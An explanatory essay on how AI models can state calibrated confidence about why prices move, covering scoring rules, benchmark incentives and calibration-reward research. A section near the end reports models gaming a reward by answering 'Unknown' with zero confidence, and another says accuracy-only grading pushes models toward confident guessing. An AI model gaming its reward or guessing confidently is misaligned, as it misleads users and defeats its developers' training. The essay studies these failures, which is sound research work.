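Bitcoin's reaction to Saturday's joint statement is weak evidence about why the price fell. Bitcoin rose about 3 percent and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had denied an immediate threat but confirmed that the weaknesses were real, so their statement could explain either a rise or a fall, as Saddam Hussein's capture could in 2003.

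A more precise test would use the few cryptocurrencies that already have quantum-resistant signatures. They attract similar traders and face the same interest rates as bitcoin, but don't share its suspected weakness. If fear about encryption was the cause, they should have fallen much less than bitcoin, or risen.

### Three answers

Suppose that someone asked an assistant on the evening of Monday 7 December why bitcoin had fallen. It could have answered with one confident cause:

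> Bitcoin fell because AI found weaknesses in the encryption that protects it.

It could have avoided any causal claim:

> Bitcoin fell from about $59,500 on Thursday to below $41,000 on Saturday. The fall coincided with a US government warning about encryption, expectations of higher interest rates and heavy selling of bitcoin futures.

Or it could have given its best explanation along with the doubts:

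> Bitcoin probably fell because people feared that AI could break the encryption it relies on. I'm about 90 percent sure this was the main trigger of the fall from $59,500 on Thursday to below $41,000 on Saturday. Forced selling by traders who had borrowed money probably made the fall much deeper. Nobody has said publicly that bitcoin's own encryption is broken. The price had also been falling since early November, mostly for other reasons. I'd be less sure if trading records showed that heavy selling began before the warning, or if quantum-resistant coins fell just as far.

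The first answer is close to the truth about the trigger, but it presents a fear as a fact. A bitcoin owner who read it might sell, believing that thieves could already take their coins. It would also mislead anyone who was asking about the fall since November.

The second answer is accurate, but it gives the warning, which has good evidence behind it, the same weight as interest rates, which have little. Neela's ban on causal words in Stock Pattern Assistant has the same effect. Futures selling doesn't belong in the same list, because it may be how the fear lowered the price.

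The third answer is the only one that could later prove too confident or not confident enough. The 90 percent is a judgement, not a calculation. The size of the fall, the order of events and the rise in cybersecurity shares all support it, and no other explanation comes close to accounting for Thursday. The hours of delay after the warning and the poor price records are reasons not to go as high as 99 percent. Even odds would be about right for the claim that the rumour triggered Friday's plunge.

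If the user wants one sentence, the assistant could say, "The fall was very probably caused by fear that AI could break bitcoin's encryption and made worse by forced selling, though nobody has shown that bitcoin itself is at risk."

### Name a cause, rank several, or name none

Naming the best-supported cause suits a reader in a hurry, and it is right when one cause dominates, as with Nvidia. Avoiding causal words protects an assistant from being wrong but does less to protect the reader, who will probably assume a cause anyway, as people in DiFonzo and Bordia's simulated market did after reading irrelevant rumours.

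It is clearer to say which event probably set off the fall and which probably deepened it than to rank the possible causes. Ranking treats the causes as alternatives, but fear and forced selling worked together in December. A split such as "60 percent fear, 40 percent forced selling" could be read as probabilities or as shares of the fall, and the evidence supports neither reading.

Many people find hedged answers useless. They ask an assistant because they don't want to weigh the evidence themselves, and a list of possibilities leaves them to do that. Hedging can also be a way to avoid blame, because no later discovery can disprove a statement like "various factors may have contributed".

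That is a good objection to vague hedging, but the doubts in the third answer are specific. A person deciding whether to sell bitcoin needs to know at least one of them, that nobody has said its encryption is broken. One way to tell a useful hedge from an evasive one is to ask whether it would have fitted any other week, as "various factors" would. Still, someone who is only curious doesn't need six sentences, and an assistant that attaches doubts to every answer teaches people to skip them.

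### How readers respond to uncertainty

Experiments suggest that readers mind uncertainty less than this objection implies. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave 4,806 people advice about uncertain events across 11 studies. Participants thought less of advisers who seemed unsure, but they did not mark down advice for containing probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from false certainty. An assistant can therefore say "about 90 percent" without apologising for it.

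Stating uncertainty in numbers also seems to reduce trust less than stating it in words. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with 5,780 people across five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than a numerical range. The result may not carry over fully to the probability that one event caused another, which is less familiar to people than a range around an official statistic.

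Readers also interpret probability words differently. David Budescu and colleagues studied this in 2009 with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 percent. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could look up the definition. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. "Very probably" in the one-sentence answer about bitcoin has the same weakness.

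With AI systems, the effect of expressing doubt depends on the phrasing. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal versions such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Expressing doubt can also lead people to reject a correct answer.

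Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence. So the third answer's length could make it more persuasive than it deserves, and the number near the start helps to offset that.

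None of these experiments involved a question about why a price had moved. To test one, researchers could give people the three bitcoin answers, then ask how likely they think it is that thieves could steal bitcoin and whether they would sell.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that bear on these answers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more careful when mistakes could do serious harm. Models should normally express uncertainty in everyday language, and give numbers when the user asks for them or the context suits them.

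The ranking doesn't determine when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. Let the cost of hedging a right answer be 1, and let *g* be the extra harm from stating a wrong answer confidently instead of hedging it. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, hedging is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p*

At 90 percent confidence, *g* has to be more than 9 for the "probably" to be worth including. For a curious reader, being wrong about what set off bitcoin's fall is hardly nine times as bad as reading a needless "probably", so a confident sentence may be fine. For someone about to sell their savings, it could easily be that bad. The claim that bitcoin's encryption is broken needs more caution than either of these cases because there is much less evidence for it.

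In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It also asks Claude to generally avoid being deliberately vague, and counts needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The first of the three bitcoin answers would fall short on calibration. The second isn't false, but it would be deliberately vague if the assistant thought fear about encryption was 90 percent likely to be the trigger and listed it beside interest rates without saying so.

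## Training models to state how sure they are of a cause

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to express the right amount of doubt, but ordinary training tends to favour confident explanations. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems that software can mark. All three kinds of training can make a model more likely to name a cause that the evidence doesn't support.

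Training text is a problem because most market reports name a cause, even for days when little happened. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can repeat errors in their training text. It also proves that even error-free text would leave a model making mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It has learned what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date. The reason a share fell on a particular day is a similar one-off fact, and a model trained on thousands of market reports can produce a plausible reason in the same way.

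Ratings may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that software trained to imitate their ratings learns the same preference. This evidence is second-hand. The effect may also depend on how an answer expresses uncertainty, since people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments did not rate advice lower for including probabilities.

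The clearest incentive to guess comes from how developers mark test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance. The other benchmark gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its instructions may still rank that response below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

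*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The models made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this simple safeguard.

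"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the marking scheme in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent, and 9 points at 90 percent. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above *t*.

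A marking scheme for questions about causes would also need to separate "I don't know" from "no identifiable cause", because the second is a claim that can be right or wrong. That answer would deserve full marks for a quiet day on which a thorough search finds nothing, and none for Nvidia's jump on 23 November.

### Two datasets that pair numbers with events

Developers can also teach the mistake by the way they select data. *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Large-Scale Multimodal Pretraining* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-TS, a collection of about a billion data points from fields such as energy, transport, health care and economics. It was built to train a model that forecasts series and detects unusual readings. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the pattern in each series, and software retrieves news from the same period.

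GPT-4o then checks whether the news fits the pattern. It is instructed to associate rises with positive factors such as growth or holidays, declines with negative shocks, and stability with a lack of disruptive events. It should also reject a pair if the change is massive and the news trivial, or the reverse. It scores each pair from 1 to 5, and a score below 3 counts as inconsistent.

The filter has a reasonable purpose, as it should remove spurious pairs, such as a report of record electricity demand paired with a series that has dropped to zero. The resulting model forecast well on series it had not been trained on, but news can improve forecasts without having caused the changes it helps predict.

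Using the same pairs to teach a model to explain changes would cause a problem. Suppose a collection has 100 rises and 100 falls, and the news has nothing to do with either, so half of each group comes with good news and half with bad. This is called a null contingency. The filter keeps only the 50 rises with good news and the 50 falls with bad news, so in the filtered data good news always comes with a rise and bad news with a fall.

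A model trained on such pairs would rarely see a share price that fell after good results because investors had hoped for better, or a crash without important news, like the one in October 1987. The rule about direction also suits some series badly, because a flood raises a river's flow and a heatwave raises demand for electricity. MM-TS contains both kinds of series. GPT-4o may well have applied the rule sensibly in those cases, but the instructions don't require it to.

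In *NUM2EVENT*, Feng and Qi (2025) trained a model to propose events from numbers alone. They intended it for settings such as financial risk and industrial operations, where an early guess is useful because figures can change before anyone has reported why. An AI agent extracted events from old reports, recorded them in a fixed form (who acted, what they did, to what, and in which direction), and matched them with figures from the same time. The two real series were weekly US petrol prices and weekly cases of flu-like illness. The model trained on data from before 2023 and then had to propose events for later periods.

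A proposed event counted as correct if at least three of its four parts matched an event in the reports. For petrol, 71.3 percent of the trained model's proposals were correct, and they covered 35.5 percent of the reported events. The corresponding figures for GPT-4, the best general-purpose model, were 50.0 and 24.5 percent. For flu, the trained model's figures were only 20.0 and 23.9 percent.

These scores measure whether an event was in the reports, not whether it moved the price. If the reports mention oil producers cutting output in most months, naming those cuts is a safe guess whatever petrol costs. Feng and Qi also had GPT-4o-mini write chains of reasoning from paired figures and events, which trained the model to connect the two whether or not the connection was real. Its output could be a useful list of possible causes for a person to check, but it would be a poor answer to "why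 did petrol go up?"

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

A better marking scheme would grade the probabilities a model gives, not just its first choice. Suppose a share price falls, and there is a 50 percent chance that event A caused it, a 20 percent chance that event B did, and a 30 percent chance that it had no identifiable cause. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if that explanation was true, 0 if not) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better.

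If the model states the true chances and A turns out to be the cause, its penalty is:

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.38

If the cause is B, the penalty is 0.98, and if there is no identifiable cause, it is 0.78. Weighting the penalties by how often each case occurs gives an expected penalty of 0.62. The table compares this with other answers the model could give.

| Stated chances of A, B and no identifiable cause | Expected Brier penalty | How often the top choice is right |
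|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 30% (the true chances) | 0.62 | 50% |
| A third each | 0.67 | No top choice |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.76 | 50% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.40 | 30% |

A test that marks only the top choice gives the same score to an honest answer and to one that gives A a 100% chance. The Brier score distinguishes them because its expected penalty is 0.62 plus the sum of the squared gaps between the stated chances and the true ones. The model therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true chances. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

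Some scoring rules that look sensible don't reward a model for stating its actual confidence. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), rather than the square of that gap. If a claim were 70 percent likely to be true, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying "70 percent" and only 0.30 for saying "100 percent". A developer who used this rule would train the model to be overconfident.

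To use a proper scoring rule, a grader needs to know only which answer was right each time, not the true probabilities. Over many questions, a model will score better by reporting its honest probabilities.

### Calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then used this reward:

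reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, naming A with 50 percent confidence scores 0.75 if A is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, an average of 0.25. Naming A with complete confidence scores 1 or −1, an average of 0. Ordinary marking would give both answers an average of 0.5.

The first term in the formula stops a model from getting a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which the squared penalty alone would allow. With both terms, an answer that has a chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average if the model states its confidence as *p*. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance.

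Damani and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 billion parameters, on math problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence, much as an assistant does when the relevant news is missing.

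They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.10 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error after ordinary training | Error with the calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
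| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The reward barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA, the dataset the model had trained on (62.1 percent instead of 63.0). On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still large. A model that assigned 80 percent confidence to its explanations of price moves could easily be right only 60 percent of the time.

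Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped much less. Its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar questions. Reminders to consider other explanations had a larger effect in Mai and colleagues' experiments with ambiguous stories, though one model then became too doubtful.

Later attempts with the reward have had mixed results. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with it and with several similar rewards remained overconfident on a set of maths problems. The reward gave better calibration than the paper's own method on familiar material, but not on new subjects. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run in which a similar reward had almost no effect on a larger Qwen model. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training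 steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers did little to tune these runs, so the failure shows only that the method doesn't always work easily.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests one possible reason is that a model can learn only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it always answers "90 percent", it never produces a "40 percent" that could earn a higher reward. The same would apply to a model that never answers "no identifiable cause", so a developer might first have to show it examples of that answer. Damani and colleagues tried this kind of warm-up in mathematics, with 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without the warm-up.

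### Several causes, or a required level of confidence

A single answer with a single confidence doesn't suit a question with several possible causes. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

One task was medical diagnosis, which is close to causal explanation because diseases cause symptoms. In one example, the model read about a patient who had a fever and was coughing up blood, and gave a 40 percent probability to tuberculosis, 30 percent to pneumonia and 30 percent to bronchitis. The calibration error for the model's first choice was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list three diagnoses without the calibration reward.

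But the answer key for this task listed the conditions that were plausible given the symptoms, and several could be correct for the same patient. The model therefore learned how likely a diagnosis was to be on the list, rather than how likely the patient was to have that disease. An assistant trained the same way on market moves would learn to judge which explanations are plausible.

The method worked less well on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The right answer was among the model's three choices for fewer than 30 percent of questions, yet its three confidences tended to add up to 100 percent. The error for its first choice was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. An assistant that did the same would divide 100 percent among three news stories and leave nothing for the possibility that none of them mattered. One remedy might be to include "no identifiable cause"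 as a possible answer, like the null event in Yu and colleagues' prediction-market system. Puri and colleagues suggest finding better ways to make the model explore during training.

Users also differ in how sure they need to be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow a confidence target stated in the question, using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because their model behaved the same way whatever the target.

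He and colleagues traced the failure to the usual training algorithm, which compares several answers to one question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, rescaling makes a penalty of 9 equivalent to a penalty of 1. They removed the rescaling and, to keep training stable, gradually reduced the largest penalties.

As the accuracy target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the smaller model went from abstaining on about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target. On difficult maths problems, higher targets reduced wrong answers much faster than right ones. The method largely failed on obscure facts, where even the larger model's accuracy fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points.

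This kind of control would suit questions about causes. Someone about to sell their investments could ask for causes that are at least 90 percent likely, while a curious reader could accept 50 percent. But He and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science and factual questions. Their result for obscure facts is a reason for caution, because the cause of a price move is more like an obscure fact than a maths problem.

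### Where the right answers could come from

All these rewards require a marker who knows the right answer, and for most market moves nobody does. Developers could use five substitutes.

In simulated data, the developer chooses the causes. Feng and Qi generated artificial series in which each event shifts the numbers by an amount estimated from real data, and one event can make others more likely. Adding these series to the training data raised the share of correct proposals for petrol from 54.1 to 71.3 percent. The developer can also include as many moves without a cause as they want, which makes simulation a natural source of examples for "no identifiable cause".

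A model may become calibrated to the simulation rather than to real data. In the invented example near the start, where news caused half of a share's moves and searchers found plausible stories on most days, finding a story justified 54 percent confidence that news caused the move. If news caused only a fifth of real moves, the same story would justify 23 percent, and a model trained on the simulation would be much too confident.

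Injected faults, like those in the software tests, produce real logs and measurements, and their cause is known for certain. But a model trained on them could learn to assume that something is always broken, unless the developer also includes healthy systems whose figures fluctuate normally.

Randomised experiments, like the test of the old and new sign-up forms, give the strongest evidence about real people. Many companies run such tests routinely, and the tests that find little or no effect would supply useful examples of causes to reject. However, an experiment measures an average effect, often imprecisely, and doesn't show what else happened in a particular week. Experiments also can't cover wars, elections or the return of a chief executive, because nobody can assign these at random.

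A developer can score a model's forecasts even if nobody knows what caused a change. If a faulty form caused a fall in sign-ups, they should recover when the company repairs it. If lasting news moved a share price, the move is less likely to reverse. The developer could ask the model what its proposed cause implies for the next few days, then score that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

The weakness of this kind of training is that rival causes often lead to nearly the same forecasts. Suppose two causes seem equally likely, and a share should hold its gain 70 percent of the time under the first and 60 percent under the second. If it holds, the first cause becomes only 54 percent likely. A forecast that comes true 90 percent of the time under the first cause and 30 percent under the second would raise that figure to 75 percent. The training would therefore need either many forecasts or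 carefully chosen ones, and a model could still score well by forecasting correctly for the wrong reasons.

Hindsight labels, like the ratings of news articles in Yu and colleagues' system, are the easiest of the five to obtain. But a proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the labels, even when they are wrong. If the labeller names event A as the cause of 80 percent of moves of a certain kind, but A causes only 50 percent of them, the model will earn the best score by assigning A a probability of 80 percent. Its probabilities would look perfectly calibrated in every test that used the same labels.

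| Source of the right answer | Use in causal explanation |
|---|---|
| Simulated data | Feng and Qi trained a model on it, but marked the model against events in reports |
| Injected faults | Researchers have tested models' diagnoses, mostly for accuracy and not for calibration |
| Randomised experiments | A proposal |
| Forecasts of what a cause implies next | A proposal, although Yu and colleagues judged their system by its price forecasts |
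| Hindsight labels | Yu and colleagues trained a model on them without checking them against known causes |

The evidence for calibration rewards is stronger, but it comes from other kinds of questions. Damani, Puri, He and their colleagues tested the rewards on factual questions, mathematics, programming and diagnosis, not on why a price, poll or business metric had moved. Because calibration worsened so much on unfamiliar subjects, developers shouldn't assume that it will carry over to such questions.

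### The risk of training a model to hedge

A reward that favors low confidence too much can teach a model not to answer correctly. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a range of rewards. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero because the model learned to give wrong answers and report low confidence in them, which Damani and colleagues' formula prevents.

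Merely doubling the weight on calibration can cause the same problem. An honest answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns:

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

This is negative whenever *p* is below 50 percent, so in those cases the model does better by giving a useless answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the weight cut accuracy from 63 to 53 percent on easy questions and from 20 to 10 percent on hard ones. It cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but made hardly any difference on another. Tan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

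The most likely cause of a market move often has a probability below 50 percent. With the doubled weight, a model would gain by declining to name a cause for any such move, even when a cause with a 40 percent probability would be worth mentioning.

Even a well-designed reward does little to discourage vague answers if the cause is unclear in every training question. In the example with events A and B, dividing the probability equally among the three possibilities raises the penalty by only 0.05 compared with stating the true chances. In a clear case, where the chances are 95, 2 and 3 percent, the penalty is 0.67 for an equal division and 0.10 for the true chances. A training set should therefore include many moves with an obvious cause, such as Nvidia's jump, as well as moves with none.

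Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should answer when the evidence is missing. It could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or offer its best guess with near-zero confidence and explain what is missing. For a price move, the second answer gives users something to investigate, but they may remember the guess and forget how low the confidence was.

These rewards score only a model's stated confidence or its decision to abstain, so the wording of its explanation needs training too. A model could learn to report a confidence of 55 percent and still write "the shares fell because of the lawsuit". To prevent that, developers could show readers the written answer, ask how likely they think it is that the lawsuit caused the fall, and reward the model when their estimates are close to 55 percent.
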